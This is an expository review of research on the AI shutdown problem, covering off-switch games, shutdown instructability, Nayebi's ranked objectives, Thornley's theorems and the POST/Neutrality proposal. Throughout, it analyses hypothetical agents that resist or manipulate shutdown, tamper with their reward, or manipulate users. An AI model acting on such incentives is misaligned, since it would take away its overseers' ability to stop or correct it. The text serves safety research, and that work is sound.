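A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. But there is a one-in-ten chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty robot then expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action. Both are better than 1, so nothing the human could tell it would change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down for the same reason. The human loses 50 this way in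 5 percent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The other games can't make up for that, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human wants. It just isn't uncertain about the thing it has wrong.

Hard-coding obedience helps because the human can tell the robot to take the safe action, and then to shut down if it starts on the risky one. This yields 1 if the robot works and 0 if it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the state in which its button works, the expected loss returns. Utility indifference, which compensates the robot for shutting down, prevents this only if avoiding that state lowers the robot's utility.

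Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified module rather than on the whole reward model being right. His objection seems stronger than Neth's, because people need an off switch most when some other part of the design has failed.

### When the human can't see everything

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human who has the same payoff as the AI. In the paper's example, she wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has either legacy or modern code for the job, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code yields the payoffs below, and not running it yields 0.

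| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 7/4, so the best possible assistant bypasses its off switch half the time. If the AI could tell the human which code it had, it could always wait, the human could choose correctly in all four cases, and they would average 2.

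Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always wait without loss if its observations add nothing relevant to the human's, and that it never needs to wait if the human's observations add nothing to its own. In other cases, giving the human more information, giving the AI less, or adding a limited message channel can make the AI wait less often. More information never lowers the payoff the two can achieve together, but it doesn't reliably make the AI wait more often.

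### Shutdown instructability

The off-switch game derives deference from the robot's objective. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) instead defines good behaviour directly, regardless of what produces it. It uses a causal model, in which arrows show which variables influence which. The agent's first decision can influence whether the human requests shutdown. Its second decision can influence whether it shuts down, which affects the human's utility. Zero utility is neutral.

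An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if we intervened to make the human request shutdown, the agent would certainly shut down.
- Vigilance: the agent's behaviour ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would have an expected utility of at least 0.

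Obedience concerns an intervention, so it covers requests the human never makes. Without the caution requirement, an agent could meet the definition while making itself so indispensable that no sensible person would turn it off.

Three guarantees follow, and the first is that the agent does no harm on average. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, the vigilant human asks the agent to shut down and it obeys. If she doesn't ask, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. Either way, the result is at least as good as shutting down, which caution ensures has a value of at least 0. This is the off-switch inequality with the human's information in place of perfect knowledge of U.

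The second guarantee is shutdown alignment, which means the agent shuts down whenever the human's information favours it. The third is non-obstruction, an idea of Alex Turner's. An agent is non-obstructive if letting it run would still be at least as good as shutting it down even if the human's values and behaviour changed. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human vigilant. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so an indispensable agent can be non-obstructive.

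Shutdown alignment is weaker than the other two properties. A chatbot could manipulate its users so that those who would be better off stopping ask it to continue, and then do the opposite of what they ask. It would shut down when it should, so it would be shutdown aligned, even though its users had no control over it. If a user came to care only about being obeyed, it would serve that user worse than a chatbot that was switched off.

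Carey and Everitt proved that, under certain conditions, a shutdown-aligned agent ensures that the human is vigilant and obeys every request it receives. The agent must be cautious, control whether it shuts down, and not shut down in every case. It must also be unsure what the human wants whenever she isn't vigilant or has asked it to stop. This uncertainty has the same role as in the off-switch game.

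They also used their framework to compare designs. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has the agent plan for both a world in which someone presses the button and a world in which nobody does, ignoring its influence on which one occurs. This fixes two failures of utility indifference described in the previous section. In the coin example, an arm that presses the button after tails no longer makes the unpressed world look better. The agent that writes software for construction machinery also has a reason to include the halt feature, because it plans for the world in which someone needs it. But it has no incentive to keep the human properly informed, so the human's vigilance must still be assumed.

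The main difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. An engineer who could write that function down could tell the agent to maximize it, and would need an off switch much less. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan. Their definition also permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as its continued operation was a net benefit.

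### Nayebi's impossibility result

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, returns to the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The first result is that no single reward function can meet all five across a certain class of environments. The agent sees only part of its environment and maximizes the sum of its rewards, discounting later ones. The class has three defining features:

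- One action shuts the agent down, after which its reward is 0 forever.
- Another action tampers with the reward, replacing every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but give the agent a positive reward.

The proof shows that the agent prefers to keep running, since shutdown gives it no reward. It also tampers with its reward whenever it can, because tampering gives it more reward than any task. A third step adds a large reward that the agent can get only by causing a catastrophe. This step needs to be fixed, because an agent that can tamper with its reward would do so instead of causing the catastrophe, but the result doesn't depend on this step.

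The theorem depends mainly on the tampering assumption, under which an agent that cares enough about the future will prefer tampering to any reward given when it shuts down on request. Without that assumption, a designer could try offering such a reward. The theorem also requires the agent to care about the rewards it will receive after tampering, so it doesn't apply to Holtman's agent, which judges the future by its present reward function.

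### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi's alternative splits the reward into five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Deference: 1 for waiting for the human, and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
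5. The task itself, with a utility between −B and B.

The agent maximizes the sum of these five, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order. If c is the size of the smallest possible nonzero impact penalty, the weights must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅ and α₄ > 2Bα₅/c.

For example, weights of 60, 40, 30, 25 and 1 are enough if B is 10 and c is 1.

Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round of the partially observed game, with messages added. Nayebi proves that every optimal agent in this game waits, keeps the switch working, says only true things, incurs no impact penalty and otherwise pursues its task. Waiting is optimal because an agent that waits instead of acting gains 2α₁ and loses at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ on everything else, and the first inequality makes the gain larger than the loss.

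This holds for any human and any distribution of information, because the reward for waiting doesn't depend on whether the human's answer is good. In the file example the agent would always wait, and a car built this way would wait for the toddler. The design avoids the fragility of the off-switch game by rewarding deference directly, much like the device that Turner found "hacky".

The argument for truthfulness is weaker because it replaces each false statement with a true one, and an agent that can't see the whole situation may not know which of its statements are false. Suppose it is 99 percent sure of something, and saying so would raise the task's expected utility by 5. With the weights above, the risk of being wrong lowers its expected score by only 0.01 × 2 × 30 = 0.6, so the agent makes the statement and is wrong one time in a hundred. This objective also rewards truthfulness rather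 than honesty, since an agent that sincerely reports a mistaken belief gets −1.

Nayebi also proved that neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other. If the task is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent does harm. An agent that never asks may do good. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi takes the conditions of vigilance and caution from Carey and Everitt and assumes that the human and the environment meet them.

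### Errors, many rounds and verification

A second theorem allows for imperfect training. The probability that the agent fails to wait, says something false or incurs an impact penalty is at most a constant (1/3 with the weights above) times the total error. To keep the bound at 1 percent with perfect planning, the learned utility must stay within 0.0075 of the true one, on a scale more than 200 points wide. The theorem needs this accuracy on every possible history. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but a low average error in training doesn't guarantee accuracy on every history.

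The extension to many rounds has more serious problems. It requires each safety margin to exceed a term that grows with the sum of all the weights and with the discount factor γ, which is how much the next round's reward counts relative to this one's. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 when c is 1. But the low-impact margin can't exceed α₄, and three other weights are larger than α₄, so the condition fails unless γ is below 1/9. For higher values Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but doesn't prove that clipping preserves the margins.

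The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 1/20, five rounds multiply it by about 168,000. The guarantee of benefit over many rounds requires the task's expected utility to be at least B, its maximum possible value, in every round, and even then the permitted error is zero.

Condition 4, on sub-agents, holds because every sub-agent in the model inherits the same five objectives. But someone who hacks an agent could change those objectives, and Nayebi proved that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, we can build an agent that runs the program and violates corrigibility if the program halts. We could then use a perfect checker to determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a particular agent that engineers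 designed to be easy to verify.

Nayebi gives an efficient test for violations within a fixed number of steps. The test simulates the agent repeatedly, and the agent passes if its estimated chance of a violation is below 1/4. An agent that committed a violation in 1 percent of runs would usually pass, even though the stated standard is a chance of zero.

In February 2026 Nayebi published a revised version, which describes the design as the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". The revision adds a penalty for changing the agent's objectives or getting people to change them. It also measures impact against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for one step, whereas the earlier version assumed that the world would otherwise stay the same.

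### Do the weight gaps give up continuity?

Nayebi calls the combination of objectives lexicographic, which would mean that no gain on a lower objective could compensate for a loss on a higher one. Such preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom. They also violate the Archimedean axiom of conjoint measurement, because no number of steps on the lower objective adds up to one step on the higher.

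But a sum with finite weights is an ordinary utility function, so Nayebi's agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including continuity. The agent that risked a false statement for a gain of 5 made the kind of trade that continuity requires. Raising the weight on truthfulness from 30 to 30,000 would shrink the risk it accepts, but not to zero. The gaps produce strict priority only where a violation is certain to lower utility by at least some fixed amount, as acting without permission does. If impact penalties can be arbitrarily small, no finite α₄ satisfies the third inequality.

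The gaps don't avoid the impossibility result either, because the weighted sum is itself a single reward. In that theorem's environments, tampering would yield more than twice the sum's maximum, so the agent would tamper. The impossibility result doesn't apply to the first theorem, whose game contains no tampering action. Even strict priority wouldn't help an agent that cares about its future rewards if tampering could overwrite the highest-ranked one.

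Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up the Archimedean property. They first consider a human whose preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task, so an additive utility function represents both. They argue that such a function can't make an agent both useful and shutdownable, because whether she wants the agent to shut down depends on what she has just told it. They therefore let the value of shutting down depend on her instruction, and give obedience strict priority over every task.

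Strict priority rules out the trades that finite weights permit, but it makes the agent much less useful when outcomes are uncertain. Almost anything an agent does might slightly change the chance that it will later fail to obey. An agent with strict priorities would choose whatever made that chance smallest, and would consider its task only to break exact ties. A designer could prevent this by telling the agent to ignore differences below some threshold, but would then have to decide how much added risk of disobedience to accept.

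## Thornley's three theorems on why useful agents interfere with the off button

The 2015 theorems on shutdown concern agents that maximize a particular kind of utility function. In 2024 Thornley reached similar conclusions from conditions on preferences. Thornley's first theorem covers many agents that no utility function can represent.

### From a preference to interference

The theorems are about trajectories, which are possible histories of an agent, and lotteries over trajectories, whose probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. In what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, the agent can Leave the shutdown button alone, try to Prevent people from pressing it, or try to Cause them to press it. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of a press is 50 percent if it chooses Leave, 10 percent if it chooses Prevent and 90 percent if it chooses Cause. Only the order of these numbers matters.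 If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately. The actions affect only the chance of a press, so interfering uses no resources.

The First Theorem assumes six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives it now.
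- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Leave, Prevent or Cause.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
- Transitivity: as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when, in a gamble between the two, it prefers a higher chance of X.

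An agent that satisfies these conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and Cause if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

To see why, suppose an agent prefers to stay on. Because it is indifferent to manipulation as such, it values staying on equally after Prevent and after Leave, and the same is true of shutting down. The three actions are therefore gambles on the same two outcomes, with a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of staying on. By Better Chances, the agent prefers the 90 percent chance, so it chooses Prevent. Backward Induction ensures that it sees its actions as these gambles, and the remaining conditions let us treat each outcome as the same whichever action led to it.

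The theorem doesn't assume completeness or continuity. Better Chances is also weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, because it doesn't involve a third option. But the theorem does require the agent to have a preference about the button.

### Why a lack of preference is fragile

The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. It assumes Option Set Independence, transitivity and completeness. If an agent satisfies these conditions and lacks a preference between X and Y, then every option it ranks above X also ranks above Y, and every option it ranks below X also ranks below Y. The same holds with X and Y swapped.

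Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y. Suppose it strictly prefers X⁺ to X. Since it also weakly prefers X to Y, by transitivity it weakly prefers X⁺ to Y. If it also weakly preferred Y to X⁺, it would weakly prefer X to X⁺, which contradicts the assumption. So it strictly prefers X⁺ to Y. The other cases work the same way.

Thornley's example is an agent trained to discover facts. It can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory, so there are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. Among trajectories of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If the agent lacked a preference between one short trajectory and two different long ones, it would have to be indifferent between the two long ones, but it prefers the one with more facts. For each short trajectory, the agent can therefore lack a preference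 with respect to at most one long trajectory. So it lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and has one in at least 30.

As the agent makes finer distinctions, the share of pairs in which it can lack a preference shrinks. With 100 possible numbers of facts at each length, it can lack a preference in at most 100 of the 10,000 pairs, or 1 percent.

Thornley admits that the example is too neat, since a useful agent only needs to generally prefer more facts to fewer. The count also doesn't measure how often an agent will face each pair. But designers can't easily ensure that an agent faces only ties, because its prospects keep changing. In the 2015 model, a shutdown payoff that matched the agent's prospects stopped matching them as soon as the agent's luck changed.

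### What patient agents will give up

Interfering with a button usually takes time and resources, so an agent with only a slight preference about whether it is pressed might not bother. The Third Theorem is about how much an agent would sacrifice to interfere.

Thornley uses a number, called a utility, to represent how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ is a trajectory with utility 6 at the first step and 2 at the second, after which someone presses the button and the agent shuts down. The Pareto Indifference condition justifies this notation by requiring the agent to be indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. The theorem also assumes Option Set Independence, completeness, transitivity and some patience, meaning the agent will accept less utility now for enough extra utility later.

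Let N be a trajectory in which the agent keeps running. N⁺ is the same except that the agent gives up some utility early on and gets more later. N⁻ is the same except that the agent gains that amount early on and loses some later. If the agent is patient enough, it prefers N⁺ to N and N to N⁻. Let S be the same as N until just before the time of the later gain or loss, when someone presses the button.

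By completeness, the agent weakly prefers N to S or S to N. If it weakly prefers N to S, then by transitivity it prefers N⁺ to S, so it would give up the early utility to keep running. If it weakly prefers S to N, it prefers S to N⁻, so it would give up the early utility to be shut down. If it is indifferent between N and S, both conclusions follow, so exact indifference at one point doesn't prevent either preference.

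For example, let utility be the number of facts the fact-finding agent discovers at each step. A reasonably patient agent prefers discovering nothing now and 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 facts now and none at the next step, whatever happens afterwards. In particular, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose it is also indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, because it places no value on an extra step without discoveries. Then it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would give up 50 facts now to avoid shutdown at the next step and discover 101 facts instead.

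More patient agents would forgo even more. But the theorem compares trajectories and doesn't show that an agent will ever get the chance to trade facts for survival. The example also depends on the agent being indifferent between two trajectories of different lengths. If it had a preferential gap between them instead, the conclusion wouldn't follow.

### Which conditions could engineers drop?

For each condition, Thornley asks whether engineers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether violating it would help keep the agent shutdownable. In the 2024 paper, Thornley found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

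Backward Induction and Better Chances look like the hardest conditions for a useful agent to violate. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, and Better Chances seems necessary for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Engineers might be able to train useful agents that violate transitivity or the condition on indifference-shifted lotteries, but it is hard to see how those violations would make the agents leave the button alone.

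Utility indifference, Armstrong's proposal to compensate an agent for shutting down, violates Option Set Independence. Thornley thinks this approach has some promise but points to the failures that critics found in 2015.

The most natural condition to drop is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Engineers could try to train an agent to be averse to manipulating the button by rewarding it for leaving the button alone. Thornley's first worry is that this aversion might not be general enough. An agent trained not to block access to the button could still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or create copies of itself that ignore it. No simple formula covers everything that counts as manipulation, so the agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training.

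The aversion might also be too weak. After training, the agent could find an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals, and this might outweigh the aversion. By the Third Theorem, a patient agent may be willing to make large sacrifices to influence the button, which could include acting against its aversion.

This second worry doesn't apply to the kind of agent Benavoli and colleagues propose, for which no gain could outweigh disobedience. Such an agent would violate Pareto Indifference, because it would prefer to have obeyed even when its utilities and the time of shutdown were the same either way. But giving obedience strict priority makes an agent much less useful when outcomes are uncertain.

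Engineers could also make an agent impatient by rewarding it more for facts it discovers early. Thornley considers this promising, but argues that every reduction in patience makes the agent less useful. It's also unclear whether people could always make interfering require a greater sacrifice than the impatient agent would accept. Hudson's corrigibility transformation suggests that the trade-off between patience and usefulness isn't as strict as Thornley implies, because its agent is myopic but can still carry out long projects.

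Thornley has since proposed dropping the remaining condition, completeness. The First Theorem doesn't assume completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps can still satisfy all the theorem's conditions. The gaps help only if they remove the agent's preference about the button.

### The courier problem

Audere (2023) published a separate proof on the forum LessWrong, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*. It concerns an agent that should pursue a utility function U while remaining indifferent to some event, such as its own shutdown. Audere considers two conditions:

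- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.
- Weak indifference: if one action has higher expected utility than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

Under weak indifference, the agent won't give up utility to change the probability of the event. Audere presents this as following from one formalization of the 2015 conditions that the agent neither prevent nor cause a button press. The condition on bets comes from the requirement that the agent otherwise pursue its normal goal.

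To show that the two conditions conflict, Audere imagines a war between Northland and Southland. The agent should be indifferent to who wins, but it can bet on the result by sending a courier to either country. The courier argues for peace so persuasively that the country he visits has only a 10 percent chance of winning. He also charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Expected U |
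|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, the agent should bet on Southland rather than Northland, because the destination sets the odds and this bet has higher expected utility. But weak indifference requires the agent to prefer placing the same bet in Southland, which avoids the fee whoever wins. If the courier goes to Southland, Northland is the better bet. Weak indifference then requires the agent to prefer placing that bet in Northland. This is the action we started with, so the agent's preferences form a cycle. Audere shows how to construct a similar problem for any utility function that isn't constant.

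The proof assumes only that preferences don't form cycles. It doesn't assume completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps still has to violate one of the two conditions. The important question is which one it violates and how badly.

The 2015 version of utility indifference violates the condition on bets, because the agent chooses as if nobody will press the button. The agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if someone does, even when someone is almost certain to press it.

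One reader of the post argued that a corrigible agent should violate this condition. Suppose an AI's task is to make people more intelligent. It can run careful studies, or it can release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. Both plans carry almost no risk of shutdown, so an agent that satisfies the condition on bets would prefer the virus. This is a good objection to the condition as Audere states it, because two plans can make shutdown equally unlikely when only one of them manipulates people.

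### What the theorems are evidence for

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two of the researchers behind the 2015 work, treat difficulties of this kind as evidence about intelligence itself. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes corrigibility as "anti-natural" because an agent solves hard problems by finding ways around obstacles, and a programmer's safeguard is one more obstacle. Another supplement, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, defends drawing conclusions from simple models. They argue that if there were a natural design for an AI that lets people correct it, we might hope to find a simple version of it in these models. MIRI ran workshops with mathematicians to look for one, but nobody had a really good idea.

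They concede that far fewer people have worked on this than on string theory, so the failure of a few workshops is weak evidence. They also compare their models to physics exercises about frictionless planes, arguing that someone who can't solve the exercise will find the real problem harder still. But a simplified problem can be harder than the real one if it adds a constraint that real agents needn't satisfy, and completeness may be such a constraint. Thornley's theorems support the MIRI view only if capable agents have to meet the theorems' conditions.

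MIRI's best reply is that, even with a design that works on paper, training might produce something that looks like corrigibility in tests but fails as the AI becomes more capable. Any exception to the AI's usual problem-solving would be fragile, because the AI would find ways around it using the same abilities it uses to solve other problems.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that developers don't need to build AIs whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue to extremes. This claim is most plausible for AIs of intermediate ability. Views also differ within MIRI, where the researcher Max Harms largely shares the institute's pessimism but proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. When Harms discussed the idea with Robert Wiblin in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested it.

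Thornley uses the theorems to guide a search for preferences that would keep agents both shutdownable and useful. This seems a better use of an impossibility result than assuming it applies to all capable agents, although the search may fail.

Thorstad questions how much the theorems show about catastrophic risk. To avoid an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, an agent only has to shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to one. Thorstad points out that nobody has asked the agent in the First Theorem to shut down, and that a request might change its preferences. He compares it to his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but prefers to drop it when told to.

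Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request gives the agent evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that wanted to keep running may now prefer to shut down, even if it is indifferent to button manipulation as such. The request also becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that cares about human preferences won't be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, so it will violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

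Thornley's framework allows a strong reply to the point about beliefs, because the lotteries in the First Theorem already reflect whatever the agent believes. The theorem therefore applies even after a request to shut down, and an agent that still prefers to keep running will choose Prevent. The request changes this preference only if the agent also dislikes the outcome that people fear. Carey's robot with a sign error ignored an instruction to shut down because it valued the harmful outcome. Such an agent would treat a request mainly as evidence that someone was about to press the button.

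Thornley worries that a trained aversion might be too narrow or too weak, and the same worry applies to a trained respect for requests. Thorstad answers that engineers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and to resist requests to stop. Thornley argues for a much weaker claim, that it will be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad compares such agents to his dog, who doesn't always do what he wants either, but "he will not eat me". A catastrophe would also hinder many of the goals an agent might have.

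Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which might seem to supply the missing assumption about what agents prefer. Krakovna and Kramár assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in training. In an unfamiliar situation, we can turn a reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on by swapping the rewards of two states. This works if the agent cares enough about the future and can keep returning to one of those states. With many such states, most of the reward functions the agent might have learned favour carrying on. Thorstad replies that training also shapes behaviour in new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

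Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish that dangerous AI systems would resist shutdown. Establishing that would take evidence that the systems care little about human preferences, even after an emphatic warning. But Thornley asks when engineers can be confident that an agent won't interfere with its off button, and for that they would need evidence that the agent cares enough about those preferences.

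## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

Thornley's First Theorem applies only to agents that have a preference about the shutdown button. In the 2025 paper, Thornley proposes training agents to have no such preference, however good or bad the alternatives are. Thornley calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
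- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown, so ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ has length 2. Suppose the numbers are quantities of paperclips, and the agent cares about nothing else. It prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨3, shutdown⟩, but it has no preference between either of these and ⟨1, 1, shutdown⟩. These are preferential gaps, so the agent's preferences are incomplete. If it must choose between trajectories of different lengths, it picks a length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length.

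### From trajectories to lotteries

A real agent doesn't know how long it will run, so it has to choose between lotteries. Thornley therefore extends POST to lotteries. The agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries, which are lotteries that give positive probability to the same set of lengths. The probabilities can be very different. For example, a lottery with a 99 percent chance of shutdown after one step and a 1 percent chance after two is the same length, in this sense, as a lottery with those probabilities swapped.

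Engineers could train agents to satisfy the extended condition directly, but Thornley also derives it from POST and three further conditions. Under the first, Negative Dominance, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. If two lotteries have no trajectory lengths in common, POST rules out any such preference, so the agent has no preference between the lotteries either.

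Lotteries that share only some of their lengths are harder to deal with. In the table below, each column is an equally likely state of the world, and each entry gives the money the agent makes and whether its trajectory is short or long.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
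| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

An agent would have cyclic preferences if it preferred one option to another whenever the first was better in two states and it had no preference in the third. It would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on down the table, but it would also prefer F to A.

Thornley's other two conditions turn this into a proof. Acyclicity forbids cycles of preference. If an agent has a preference between even one pair of partly overlapping lotteries, Non-Arbitrariness requires it to prefer one option to another whenever the first is better in almost every state and worse in none. However high a probability "almost every" stands for, short of certainty, a long enough table of this kind produces a cycle, so the agent can't have any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries. Non-Arbitrariness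 is the least obvious of the three conditions, but the proposal doesn't depend on it if engineers train agents to satisfy the extended condition directly.

One objection is that the agent will choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley replies that competent agents always face same-length lotteries. If a Bayesian agent gives a length zero probability, no evidence can raise it, and the agent will bet against that length at any odds. A competent agent will therefore give every length at least a tiny probability, whichever action it takes.

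### Paying to change the odds

The next condition is called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Under this condition, an agent with no preference between several outcomes prefers not to give anything up to change their probabilities. Thornley's example is an ice cream shop that gives away ice cream and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the server to bias the wheel, whether the customer is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap between them.

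Thornley also expects ordinary training to instil this condition. An agent that fetches coffee may choose at random between two identical cups. If it spent its user's money to influence which cup the barista handed over, its developers would train it not to.

More exactly, suppose one lottery gives X₁, X₂ and so on, and another gives Y₁, Y₂ and so on, each with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the agent has no preference between any two of the Xs, weakly prefers each X to the corresponding Y, and strictly prefers at least one X to its corresponding Y. Then the agent prefers the first lottery to the second, whatever the probabilities.

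To apply this to shutdown, let X₁ be what the first lottery yields if the agent runs for one step, X₂ what it yields if the agent runs for two, and so on. By the extended version of POST, the agent has no preference between these parts, so it prefers one same-length lottery to another if the first is at least as good at every length and better at some length. Thornley calls this Neutrality. Roughly, a neutral agent never gives anything up to change when it shuts down.

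Suppose people want to shut down an agent that makes paperclips. Resisting would use up the resources needed to make one paperclip, but would make a longer run much more likely. The table gives the total number of paperclips for each run length, with the probability of that length in brackets.

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (0.9) | 3 (0.1) |
| Resist | 0 (0.1) | 2 (0.9) |

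Allow yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average, and Resist yields 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an agent that maximizes expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because Allow yields more paperclips at both lengths (1 rather than 0, and 3 rather than 2).

To generalize from this case, Thornley adds two conditions. The first is that for every way of resisting shutdown, some way of allowing it is at least as good at every length and better at one. The second is that when the agent has more than two options, it never chooses one that is worse, by its own preferences, than another available option. A neutral agent that meets the second condition never resists shutdown in situations that meet the first.

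Thornley argues that resisting shutdown would set an agent back in almost every situation, because the agent could nearly always put the time, energy or computing power into its goals instead. The same argument applies to seeking shutdown. Holtman's safety layer also relied on interference using up resources, but Thornley's version is more demanding, since interference must not leave the agent better off for any given length of time before shutdown.

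### Adding up utility across lengths

Neutrality alone doesn't make an agent useful. Suppose an agent can Exploit, making $1 now and nothing later, or Invest, making nothing now and $3 later. The agent has a 1 percent chance of shutting down before the later payment. Exploit is better if it shuts down early and Invest is better if it doesn't, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For each length i, the agent's preferences over lotteries of that length satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function uᵢ represents them. By Neutrality+, the agent prefers X to Y, where both contain the same n lengths, whenever

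u₁(X₁) + … + uₙ(Xₙ) > u₁(Y₁) + … + uₙ(Yₙ).

The formula doesn't include the probabilities of the different lengths. But the sums are meaningless until the utility functions share a unit, because under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem we can choose each function's unit separately.

Thornley supplies the common unit with a condition called the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose 1926 work on measuring belief inspired it. Consider two lotteries:

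- Early: a 50 percent chance of ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and a 50 percent chance of ⟨0, 0, shutdown⟩.
- Late: a 50 percent chance of ⟨0, shutdown⟩ and a 50 percent chance of ⟨0, 1, shutdown⟩.

If the agent is indifferent between Early and Late, an extra dollar adds as much utility in a short trajectory as in a long one. Engineers could instil this indifference by training the agent to choose at random between the two, and then to reliably choose an improved version of either one over the other. The second step is needed to rule out a preferential gap. Thornley proves that one such indifference fixes the exchange rate between the two lengths for all other lotteries.

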